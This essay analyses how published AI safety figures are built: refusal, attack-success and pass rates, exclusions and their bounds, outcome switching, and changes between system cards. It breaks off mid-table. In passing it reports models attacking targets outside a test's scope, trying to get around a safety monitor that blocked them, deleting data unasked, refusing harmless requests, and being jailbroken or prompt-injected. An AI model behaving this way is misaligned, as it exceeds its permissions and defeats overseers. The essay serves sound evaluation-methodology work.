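# Denominators, exclusions and scope in published AI safety figures

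## What a published safety figure is made of

A safety figure is a published rate or count offered as evidence of how safely an AI system behaves. The developers of large AI models publish most of these figures, chiefly in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their tests and safeguards. Outside testers, such as the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), supply others, often for inclusion in the developer's own card. Incident trackers keep public lists of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. These publishers do not share a common set of tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found that almost all leading developers report results on standard tests of capability, while reporting on tests of responsible behaviour "remains sparse". Readers therefore often have only a developer's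 result on its own test, and have to judge that result by how the developer produced it.

### Four kinds of figure

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. A higher rate is better only when the model should decline the requests. One such test uses jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its refusals. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On harmless requests, the measure is called the over-refusal rate, and lower is better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an over-refusal rate of 0% on its programming interface and 0.34% on the Claude.ai website, measured on prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages.

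The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that a grader judges to have produced forbidden behaviour. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an example from Gray Swan, which used 1,810 indirect prompt injection attacks. In these attacks, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. With 15 attempts allowed per scenario, Gray Swan estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

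The pass rate is the share of test tasks, or of runs of those tasks, that a grader scores as successful. In safety testing, a high pass rate can be bad news because many tasks measure dangerous skills. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which differs from Fable 5.1 only in its safeguards, on 50 categories of crash in the Firefox 147 browser, with five runs per category. The model wrote a full working exploit in 245 of the 250 runs, or 98.0%.

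An incident count has no denominator. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. This 55% rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporting. A separate OECD monitor reached 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*; AI News notes that the OECD collects its cases through a broader automated pipeline.

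### The parts of a rate

One of OpenAI's headline claims shows how many choices go into a single figure. In its launch summary, OpenAI wrote that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks. According to the system card, OpenAI took past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had each model write a new one. Another language model imitated the tools that the agent called. A monitoring model then read the result and rated its severity from 0 to 4.

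The numerator is the number of cases that count as failures. For Astra, it is 34, the number of flags at severity 3 or higher. The denominator is 54,218 tasks, which gives a rate of 0.063%. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 such flags on the same tasks, or 0.135%.

The sampling frame is the list or pool that supplies the tested cases. Here it is old Codex traffic from inside OpenAI, so the rate describes the work of one company's employees. OpenAI warns against reading the result as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ.

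Exclusions are cases that a tester planned or observed but left out of the published figure. OpenAI kept only tasks whose conversation and workspace it could recover and in which the agent had called at least one tool. It needed the recovery filter because a task can't be replayed without its files. But the description doesn't include a count of the tasks that the filters removed, and those tasks may have been unusual in other ways. For instance, something might have gone wrong in a workspace that OpenAI could not recover.

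The classification rule sorts each case into an outcome. OpenAI defines severity 3 as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Flags at severity 1 or 2 were far more common, occurring in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting every flag in the same runs gives Astra a failure rate of about 13.7%, more than 200 times the published one, and reduces its advantage from 53% fewer flags to about 30% fewer. OpenAI has a fair case for leaving out severities 1 and 2, because they mostly cover faults such as overstated confidence, but the published rate would depend on this cutoff even if the monitor made no mistakes. Moving a case across such a cutoff, for example from "unsafe" to "not severe", is called reclassification.

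### The estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity someone wants to estimate with a figure. To define one, a tester has to specify the system, the cases, the outcome and how to treat irregular cases. For the Codex figure, the estimand is roughly how often Astra, inside OpenAI's Codex software, draws a flag of severity 3 or higher when it completes the last turn of a recoverable, tool-using task from OpenAI's staff. The broader question of how often Astra misbehaves has no single answer.

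The same test runs can be used to estimate several different quantities. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, compares two AI systems that solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the 500 programming tasks in a test called SWE-bench. Those scores show which system solved more of the released tasks. An analyst who gives every software repository equal weight, however many tasks it contributed, measures something different and may rank the systems differently. The rule for counting repeated attempts matters even more. On another test, Huang found that counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points over a single attempt.

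*Frontier AI Forecasting* expresses the general point in notation, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) treats a test result as an observation that depends on the model, the test, its version, the prompting protocol, the computing budget, the judge and the date. A change to any one of these can outweigh the differences between models. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra carried out attacks outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%). When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Both figures are correct for the instructions used, but a summary that quoted only one would give a very different picture of the model depending on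 which one it was.

*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the term "target substitution" for replacing a hard question with an easier one that differs in substance. The term comes from a discussion of data analysis by AI, but it also fits the reading of safety figures. Suppose a customer wants to know how often Claude Fable 5 will turn away harmless work. Anthropic's over-refusal rate for the model is 0.59% of benign test prompts on Claude.ai, measured without the extra safeguards used in production. At the model's launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that those safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. Neither figure answers the customer's question, because the first is a share of prompts and omits the safeguards, while the second is a share of sessions and mixes harmless requests with harmful ones.

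### Exclusion bounds

When a publisher gives the share of cases that it left out, a reader can calculate how much the omission could matter. Suppose a test has N cases, a share e of them is missing from the figure, and the failure rate among the rest is r. The remaining cases number N(1 − e), so they contain rN(1 − e) failures. The eN missing cases contain at least no failures and at most eN. Adding these extremes to the known failures and dividing by N gives limits for the full rate R:

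r(1 − e) ≤ R ≤ r(1 − e) + e

The exclusion bounds are the lowest and highest failure rates possible once the excluded cases are counted. For example, if 100 of a test's 1,000 cases are excluded and the published failure rate is 1%, then 9 of the 900 counted cases failed. Anywhere from 0 to 100 of the excluded cases could also be failures, so the bounds are 0.9% and 10.9%.

The distance between the bounds is always e, whatever the failure rate. An exclusion of 10% therefore hardly disturbs a rate near one half and can swamp a small one:

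| Published failure rate, with 10% of cases excluded | Lowest full rate | Highest full rate | Highest rate as a multiple of the published one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 9% | 19% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 10.9% | 10.9 |
| 0.063% | 0.057% | 10.06% | about 160 |

By this formula, the full failure rate could be roughly double the published one if the excluded share is about as large as the published rate. For the Codex figure, 34 missing tasks on top of the 54,218 would be enough for that.

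Sampling error is separate from the uncertainty caused by exclusions, and in large tests it can be much smaller. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found no falsified data labels in 20,000 control runs of Astra on a simulated research task. If the true rate were p, the probability of finding none in n runs would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, or 0.015% in this case. If another 200 runs had been missing without explanation, the upper exclusion bound would have been about 1%, some 66 times as high. In small tests, sampling error is a problem even when no runs are missing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concludes that the eight test suites it examines are adequate for harm rates around 1 in 100 but inadequate for rates around 1 in 10,000.

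The bounds are a worst case, and using them doesn't require believing that every missing case failed. They separate what the data establish from what the reader has to take on trust. Some researchers already publish them. *The Organization of Inference* (2026), a study of AI agents on programming tasks, had valid results for 719 of 720 planned runs in one comparison. Following a plan fixed in advance, it reports the analysis with the missing run counted as a failure and again as a success, which moves the measured effect by 0.42 percentage points. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) uses the same procedure and adds a useful safeguard by requiring testers to record a run that exhausts its budget as a failure, not as "unknown". None of its runs were unscorable, so the two bounds coincide.

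Exclusions can also change a comparison. *DRAFT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional design work, originally left three cases out of its analysis of Claude, two because of a routing fault and one because of a subscription limit. Claude succeeded in 16 of the remaining 17, or 94%. Its rate over all 20 cases would be 80% if it had failed all three excluded cases and 95% if it had succeeded in all three. OpenAI's Astra succeeded in 14 of the same 17, two fewer than Claude. After the researchers filled the gaps with Claude's first repeat attempts, one of which failed, Claude's lead fell to one case.

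### Stated limits and quiet ones

Every test leaves something out, and a limit that the publisher states and justifies need not mislead anyone. Anthropic removed two tasks from an automated attack test because they broke in a new test environment, added seven others, listed the changes and reran its older models on the revised set. Readers can also check a stated reason. OpenAI said it dropped two prompt injection tests from the Astra card because recent models had saturated them, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published eight weeks earlier, shows GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 1.000 on one of these tests, which fits the explanation, and 0.910 on the other, a failure rate of 9%. For that second test, the explanation holds only if newer models had scored close to the maximum.

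Readers can at best infer a limit that a publication doesn't state. The UK AI Security Institute's results list 499 runs alongside 500, which suggests that one run is missing, and the card does not explain why. The missing run matters little here, because the failure rate would be 12.0% if it had not failed and 12.2% if it had. If it had belonged to the group with 2 failures, those rates would have been 0.4% and 0.6%, so one run could have raised the rate by half.

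Some publishers name an exclusion but don't say how large it is. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. To make such forecasts, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply and has the new model write another. For GPT-5.6, it left out conversations from users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models, as well as multimodal conversations, such as those with images. It did not give the share of traffic it excluded. If that share were 1%, the rate across all traffic could be anywhere from 8.5 per 100,000, if none of the excluded turns violated the policy, to roughly 1,009, if all of them did. The true share is probably larger, and readers cannot calculate the bounds without it.

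Quiet scope narrowing means reducing what a figure covers without giving readers enough information to work out the effect. Narrowing is still quiet if a footnote names the exclusion but omits its size. The term does not imply bad faith. OpenAI cites its privacy policy as the reason for the limit on users' data, and routing faults and broken test environments are ordinary accidents. A publisher that drops cases because a server failed can print the same number as one that drops them because the results looked bad. Readers usually cannot tell the motive from the page, but the exclusion bounds are the same either way.

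### The same problem in trials and audits

Patients often leave clinical trials because a treatment fails or makes them ill, so a trial that counts only those who finish can make the drug look better than it is. Trial statisticians responded with rules such as intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the group they were assigned to. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) draw a parallel between clinical trials and attack success rates. They argue that no one would accept a comparison of two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, yet jailbreak studies commonly compare rates that differ in this way.

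Financial auditors cannot check every transaction, so they test a sample from the company's records. A payment that was never recorded cannot enter the sample, and a sampled payment without paperwork is more likely than most to conceal an error. If auditors cannot test the undocumented payment in any other way, auditing standards require them to count it as an error.

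## Fixing the measure in advance and keeping it the same between releases

Counting every patient protects a trial's denominator, but researchers can still mislead readers by changing what they measure. A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, hospital stays and blood pressure at several dates. Researchers judge the drug by results called outcomes and give the most weight to the primary outcome. In outcome switching, researchers plan one set of outcomes and publish another without telling the reader. They might leave out a planned outcome, add a new one or present a primary outcome as a minor one.

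Switching outcomes can make a chance result look like a real effect. Under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a useless drug has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing to have an effect on any single outcome. If a trial has 12 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one passes the threshold is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Outcomes in real trials overlap, which usually lowers the figure, but a researcher who picks the outcome after seeing the data still has far more than a 5% chance of finding an apparent effect.

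Trial registration makes a switch of outcomes detectable, because researchers enter their planned outcomes in a dated public register before the first patient joins. The law requires this in the United States and several other places. CONSORT, a widely endorsed guideline for reporting trials, still allows researchers to change outcomes after a trial has begun, as long as they declare and explain the changes in the paper.

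### The COMPare project

A register only helps if someone compares it with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015. CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsing its guideline. The team found a public protocol, or detailed trial plan, dated before the trial began for only 29 of the 67 trials, and used the registry entry for the rest. Two researchers and a senior academic checked each trial and counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change.

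The papers correctly reported 76% of the trials' 97 planned primary outcomes. Of the 818 planned secondary outcomes, 55% appeared at all. The papers also added 365 undeclared outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial. Discrepancies in 58 trials (87%) needed a correction. This figure measures undeclared changes, not how many treatments looked better as a result. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of eight relevant studies, in which switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

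The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* published 16 of 20 after an average delay of 150 days. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took the team one to seven hours per trial. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* also cited a lack of space, although the papers they had published included unplanned outcomes. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a better argument, that plans can turn out to be poor and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". But CONSORT already lets authors depart from a poor plan, provided they tell the reader.

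Trial teams often misunderstood the same rule. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in a companion paper also titled *COMPare*, analysed replies from 20 research teams and found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all of them. One team thought outcomes could be fixed after the trial had started, as long as researchers had not yet seen the data. Another wrote that its paper had said the missing cost outcomes would be published later, but Goldacre and colleagues found no such statement. A third objected to counting each measurement date as a separate outcome. It had published symptom scores for several dates that it had not specified in advance, which made 21 unplanned outcomes under CONSORT's rule.

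### What a trial protocol has to specify

A vague plan makes switching outcomes hard to detect, because almost any result will fit it. Chan, Boutron and colleagues (2025) list 34 items in *SPIRIT 2025 statement* that every protocol for a randomised trial should cover. They drew up the list after a survey of 317 people and a meeting of 30 experts. For each outcome, researchers should name the variable (for example, systolic blood pressure), the metric (change from the starting value), the method of aggregation (the average across patients) and the time point. If they write only "blood pressure", they can choose among dozens of results later.

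SPIRIT also covers irregular cases that affect a rate. Researchers should define who each analysis will include, say how they will handle missing data and explain any rule for stopping early. The protocol needs a version date, a registry number and a plan for telling people about amendments. The checklist tests whether a protocol is complete, so a trial can satisfy it and still measure something unimportant.

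### Changes between system cards

Readers of AI safety reports often want to know whether a new model is safer than the last one. Comparing the two models' system cards can show this only if the developer used the same measure in both.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests into one to remove overlaps. A merged score can stay the same while results on its parts change. Suppose a model handles 90 of 100 hate prompts and 294 of 300 harassment prompts safely, for a merged score of 384 out of 400, or 96%. If its successor handles only 84 hate prompts safely but all 300 harassment prompts, the merged score is still 96%, even though the failure rate on hate prompts has risen from 10% to 16%.

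OpenAI also renamed the "violence" category "gore" and stated that the underlying test had not changed. This explanation matters because gore was the only category in which OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models did not perform similarly to earlier ones. Without it, a reader tracing the score back through earlier releases would think the violence test had been dropped and the gore test was new.

OpenAI retests the older models in the new table using recent versions, which can differ from those it tested at launch, and warns that scores from outside the table are generally not comparable with those in it. Retesting makes the comparison within the table fairer, but a reader who compares GPT-5.5's score from its own card with GPT-5.6's from the next card may be measuring a change in grader, prompts or policy as well as the change in model.

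Changing a method can also prevent anyone from checking a prediction. OpenAI published forecasts of how often GPT-5.5 would produce forbidden content after release. By the time it had real usage data, it had changed its simulation method so much that it considered a fair check infeasible. It said it would prioritise making such checks possible in future cards.

In the next system card, OpenAI also dropped two prompt injection tests and replaced "not_unsafe", which covered the model's output, with a "safe completion rate" that covers its response and actions. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* notes that OpenAI was replacing two older tests for its Critical threshold, the highest risk level in its safety framework. The commentator said they knew too little biology to judge the new tests, and few general readers could judge them any better.

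Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026) warns that its safety results are not directly comparable with those in earlier Gemini cards because the company has improved its tests. The same sentence appears in the company's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (March 2026). Both cards give only the difference between a model's results and those of an earlier model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the multilingual safety measure, where lower is better, rose by 5.4 percentage points over Gemini 3.7 Flash. That could be a rise from 1% to 6.4% or from 20% to 25.4%. The warning also means that readers cannot add up the differences from successive cards to build a longer history.

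The two cards also show how unevenly a publisher can disclose changes. In March, Google DeepMind explained that it had reordered the rows of its table and that the types of test were the same. It described changes to the prompts and graders only in general terms, although these changes, unlike the row order, can alter the scores. In both cards, a footnote explains how to read a score for "instruction following", which does not appear in the table. The company may have dropped the measure or copied the footnote from an older card.

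Developers can withdraw information as well as scores. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's card with four of its predecessors. Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when test material gets into a model's training data. Readers need those details to judge whether a high score reflects skill or memorized answers. Simula also found that Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI and Google did.

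### Changes after publication

A figure can change within a single release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of OpenAI's launch post to track its scores for about a day. The post first gave a hallucination rate (the rate at which a model states falsehoods) of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that afternoon the rates were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening the original rates were back. Astra's rate was about a third of its predecessor's in the original version and about a fifth in the afternoon version.

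OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most tests vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, software and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. Some changes favoured competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a medical test. Readers without the archive could not have known that the numbers had changed, though the episode doesn't establish that OpenAI was selecting flattering runs. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such late changes are common and that companies should report what has changed about a test when they revise a score.

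OpenAI's change log for the Astra card partly does this. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI recorded that it had revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because of a misconfiguration. The entry gives the date and the reason but omits the old values, so a reader needs a saved copy to see how much the results changed. An earlier entry records that OpenAI removed a comparison plot "to reduce confusion".

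### Running the old and new tests together

Test developers have good reasons to change a test when models have saturated it or contamination may have inflated their scores. OpenAI suspected contamination in ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known software flaws, and built its own version from recently disclosed flaws. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model related to Astra, scored 81.7% on the original and 5.5% on the new version. Harder problems may explain some of the gap, but a developer that kept only the original would learn little about attacks on new flaws. Graders also make mistakes, and correcting a known error is more important than keeping the test unchanged.

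The remedy is an overlap run, in which the tester gives both versions of a test to the same models and publishes both sets of results. Let A be an older model and B a newer one. If A took the old test and B took the new one, the difference between their scores has two parts:

B(new) − A(old) = [B(new) − A(new)] + [A(new) − A(old)]

The first bracket compares the models on the same test, and the second shows the effect of changing the test. The reader needs A(new) to separate them.

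The Astra card reports results from two versions of a test that measures how often a model tries to get around a safety monitor that has blocked an action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs on the original version and 7.3% on a slightly updated one. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, did so in 4.3% of runs on the updated version. A reader who had only Sol's old score and Luna's new one would think Luna's rate was 0.7 percentage points lower, when on the same version it is 3.0 points lower. Some of the 2.3-point rise in Sol's rate could be random variation between runs, but OpenAI published both of Sol's scores, so readers can see the difference.

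Running the same model on both the old and new versions of a measure sometimes shows that the change hardly mattered. In the simulation of Codex traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol drew severe flags on 0.135% of the tasks that OpenAI used for the comparison with Astra. OpenAI later used a smaller set of 50,319 tasks for the comparison with GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66 flags on it, or 0.131%. Older models' HealthBench scores are also identical in the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards, which is good evidence that OpenAI kept that series continuous.

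METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published one of the most thorough overlap runs. It estimates a model's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. This is a measure of capability, but METR uses it partly to assess the risks of AI systems that work autonomously. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the organisation enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53. It then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models from the first series and printed the old and new values side by side:

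| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Scores for older models fell and scores for newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, which means growth by a factor of about 6.9 a year instead of 4.6. Most of the new estimates lie within the old margins of error, and the two trends use partly different sets of models. Still, a reader who compared GPT-4's old scores with GPT-5's new one would have mistaken some of the change in the test for progress in AI.

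METR had also changed the software that runs the tests. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and the new software. With the new software, the estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the overall change.

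An overlap run has to happen while the older models are still available. METR left some models out because their developers had withdrawn them, and ran the new tasks on two others just before they became unavailable. Such runs will be needed again, since METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged test as nearly saturated. By November, METR had another update, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks to it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

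### Restating earlier figures

Company accounts have the same problem, since a change of method can make this year's profit look better than last year's. Under the international accounting standard IAS 8, a company that voluntarily changes an accounting policy must normally restate earlier figures as if it had always used the new policy. It must also explain the change and give the size of the adjustment to each affected line. It must restate earlier figures to correct material errors too. A revised estimate, such as a new forecast of how long a machine will last, affects only current and future figures. If a company cannot practicably restate a past year, it has to explain why.

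By this standard, OpenAI restated its older models' scores by retesting them but did not publish the adjustments. The new table allows a fair comparison, but readers have to find the old card to see how far each score moved. METR comes closer to the accounting rule because it published the adjustments and explained why it did not retest some models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's regularly updated page, keeps both series available under separate names, with a dated log.

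The log for 3 March 2026 records the correction of a mistake in METR's statistical model. METR assumes that a model's chance p of completing a task depends on the human completion time t as follows:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here h is the time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The calculation included a penalty on large values of β, which made the curves too flat and overstated the horizons of the strongest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting this reduces the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. The log entry doesn't include the size of the reduction, so readers need to know about the separate post to find it.

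The analysis needs to be fixed in advance, as well as the tasks. In the same post, METR tried several other reasonable curves on the same runs, and some of them lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. An analyst who chose the curve after seeing the results could therefore change the headline figure by about a third.

### What a registration for an AI safety test would contain

Most of the SPIRIT items have a direct equivalent in AI testing. A registration could use the following entries, which the tester would post before the first scored run:

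| Item in a trial protocol | Entry for an AI safety test |
|---|---|
| Registry number and version date | A public, dated location for the plan and every later version |
| Role of the sponsor | Who builds, runs and grades the test, and whether the developer can block publication |
| Eligibility criteria | The sampling frame, each filter and the number of cases it removes |
| Treatment and comparator | The exact model version, safeguards, instructions, tools and reasoning effort, and the older models to run alongside it |
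| Outcomes | What the grader will count as a failure, the denominator, the number of attempts and the way categories combine |
| Sample size | The number of prompts and repeats, and the lowest failure rate they could detect |
| Blinding | Whether graders will know which model produced an output |
| Analysis groups and missing data | How refused, crashed, timed-out and cheating runs will count |
| Statistical methods | The main comparison, any curve or threshold, and the correction for testing many categories |
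| Stopping rules | When testing ends and what would justify a rerun |
| Amendments | A dated log with the old text, the new text and the reason |

Several of these entries would settle questions about published figures. For instance, the size of Astra's lead in the Codex simulation depends on the severity cutoff, and a dated entry would let OpenAI prove that it chose the cutoff before seeing the results. The entry for irregular runs can matter just as much, because METR's (2026) result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Reasoning effort needs an entry because OpenAI's launch post reports the highest score at any effort setting, and the best of several noisy results tends to be too high.

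The statistical entry would have helped with the GPT-5.6 forecasts. OpenAI called a change significant if a difference at least that large had less than a 10% chance of appearing when nothing had really changed. It disclosed that it had not corrected for testing many categories. If ten independent categories were tested this way and none had really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

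Some AI researchers already work this way. The plan behind *The Organization of Inference*, for example, prevented its researchers from choosing the more convenient way to treat their one missing run. Randomised trials are also now used in AI safety testing. In February 2026, Luca Righetti published lessons on METR's website from helping to run one on AI and biology. When such trials have human participants, researchers can use SPIRIT almost unchanged.

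### Speed and exploration

AI developers usually repeat a safety test from one model to the next, so the first registration would take real work, but later ones would mostly copy it with a new model name and a list of changes. Developers can object that they release models too quickly to register tests in advance, since OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards only eight weeks apart, while a drug trial can take years. But METR needs at least one to two weeks for each time-horizon estimate, so filling in a form would add little to the schedule.

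Exploratory testing is harder to fix in advance. People who look for jailbreaks adapt to what the model does, and the most valuable discovery may be one nobody planned for. A rule that allowed only planned tests would have excluded one of OpenAI's tests for Astra, which the company built in response to a security incident a few weeks before the release.

Researchers reporting a trial can still publish unplanned results if they label them as unplanned. The COMPare team did this with two outcomes it added at the end of its study. Another option is to test in two stages, as METR does. It first explores a model's behaviour on a small set of development tasks, where it can adjust tools and fix faults, and then runs a separate, larger set for the score. A tester could register the second stage after finishing the first. For open-ended attacks, the plan could fix the hours, the number of attackers,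 their access and the definition of success, but leave the choice of methods to the attackers.

A public plan might also reveal test questions to developers or to models in training. The tester can avoid this by instead publishing a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code computed from the file. Anyone who later receives the plan can recompute the code and confirm that the file hasn't changed.

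The most serious difficulty is that AI tests are easy to run in private. A drug company cannot treat hundreds of patients overnight, but METR's roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, so a developer could see the results before registering the plan. Registration is more convincing when the developer commits to the test before training the next model, or when an outside tester files the plan before receiving access. Someone independent would also have to compare the plan with the report, because 87% of the trials in COMPare needed correcting even though the journals had public registers and an agreed guideline.

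## Choosing the system, the requests and the kinds of harm to test

A tester can register a plan, follow it exactly and still publish a figure that measures something other than what the reader wants to know. Before the first run, the tester has to decide whether to test the model alone or the product people use, whether to send ordinary or difficult requests, and which kinds of harm to look for. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card is a useful example because OpenAI varied these choices between tests and disclosed most of them.

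### The model and the product around it

People usually reach a commercial AI model through other software that can block its answers. With GPT-5.6, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks. If it does, a second model checks the content and blocks high-risk answers. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, also have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through.

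OpenAI runs its main tests of forbidden content without these safeguards, to check that the model behaves acceptably by itself. These tests are useful because filters can fail. But they don't measure how often users receive harmful answers, which the filters should reduce, or how often users are refused harmless ones, which the filters may increase.

For biology, OpenAI reports results for the model and the filters separately. Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe prompts without any filters, and the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in its own test. If the model and the monitor failed independently on the same kind of prompt, their failure rates of 5.7% and 5.2% would multiply, and only 0.3% of dangerous requests would succeed. But up to 5.2% could succeed if the monitor tended to miss the answers that the model should have refused. OpenAI trained the two layers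 separately to make shared failures less likely, but it also tested them on different prompts. To measure the combined rate, it would have to run one set of prompts through the whole product.

The same applies to over-refusal. Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of benign biology prompts. OpenAI's table for the monitor has no false-alarm rate, so a biologist using the product may be blocked on more than 1.1% of benign prompts.

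A test of the whole product can also be narrow. OpenAI's automated search found a jailbreak that succeeded on 83% of tasks with blocking off, 10% with blocking on and 0% after further fixes. The 0% applies only to that jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about. The UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its testing and expects to find more.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report results from both before and after adding safety measures. The "before" result shows what an attacker could get by defeating the protections, for example with a jailbreak or a stolen copy of the model. The "after" result shows whether the protections work. However, a model may do well on the "after" test only because it knows too little to be dangerous. Its result would then be poor evidence that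 the same safeguards would hold on a more capable successor.

Bowen and colleagues give an example with two older models, GPT-4o and o1, which both scored 70–75% on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge scores alone would have made the two models look equally risky. The researchers had no access to versions without safety measures, so they instead tested knowledge with questions too innocuous to trigger refusals.

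Bowen and colleagues want the "before" result to come from a model without any safety measures, including the training that teaches it to refuse. OpenAI's tests without filters use a model that has already had this training, so they don't supply that result. The "after" result also needs a precise description, because the product's safety measures vary. Luna lacks the classifiers that monitor internal activity, vetted researchers get looser restrictions, and ChatGPT users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18 get tighter ones.

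### Difficult requests and ordinary traffic

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks consist of difficult conversations based on real use. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, because those models had largely saturated its older tests. It warns that the error rates do not represent those in average traffic.

Deployment simulation, in which OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model, is meant to represent ordinary use. OpenAI used it to forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns with Sol. OpenAI describes the forecasts as rates of unsafe "model-level" outputs, which suggests that they include answers a filter would block.

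OpenAI researchers have compared both methods with what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, list failure rates for several earlier models on difficult prompts and in real use. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

| Kind of content | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures in real use, per 100,000 turns |
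|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

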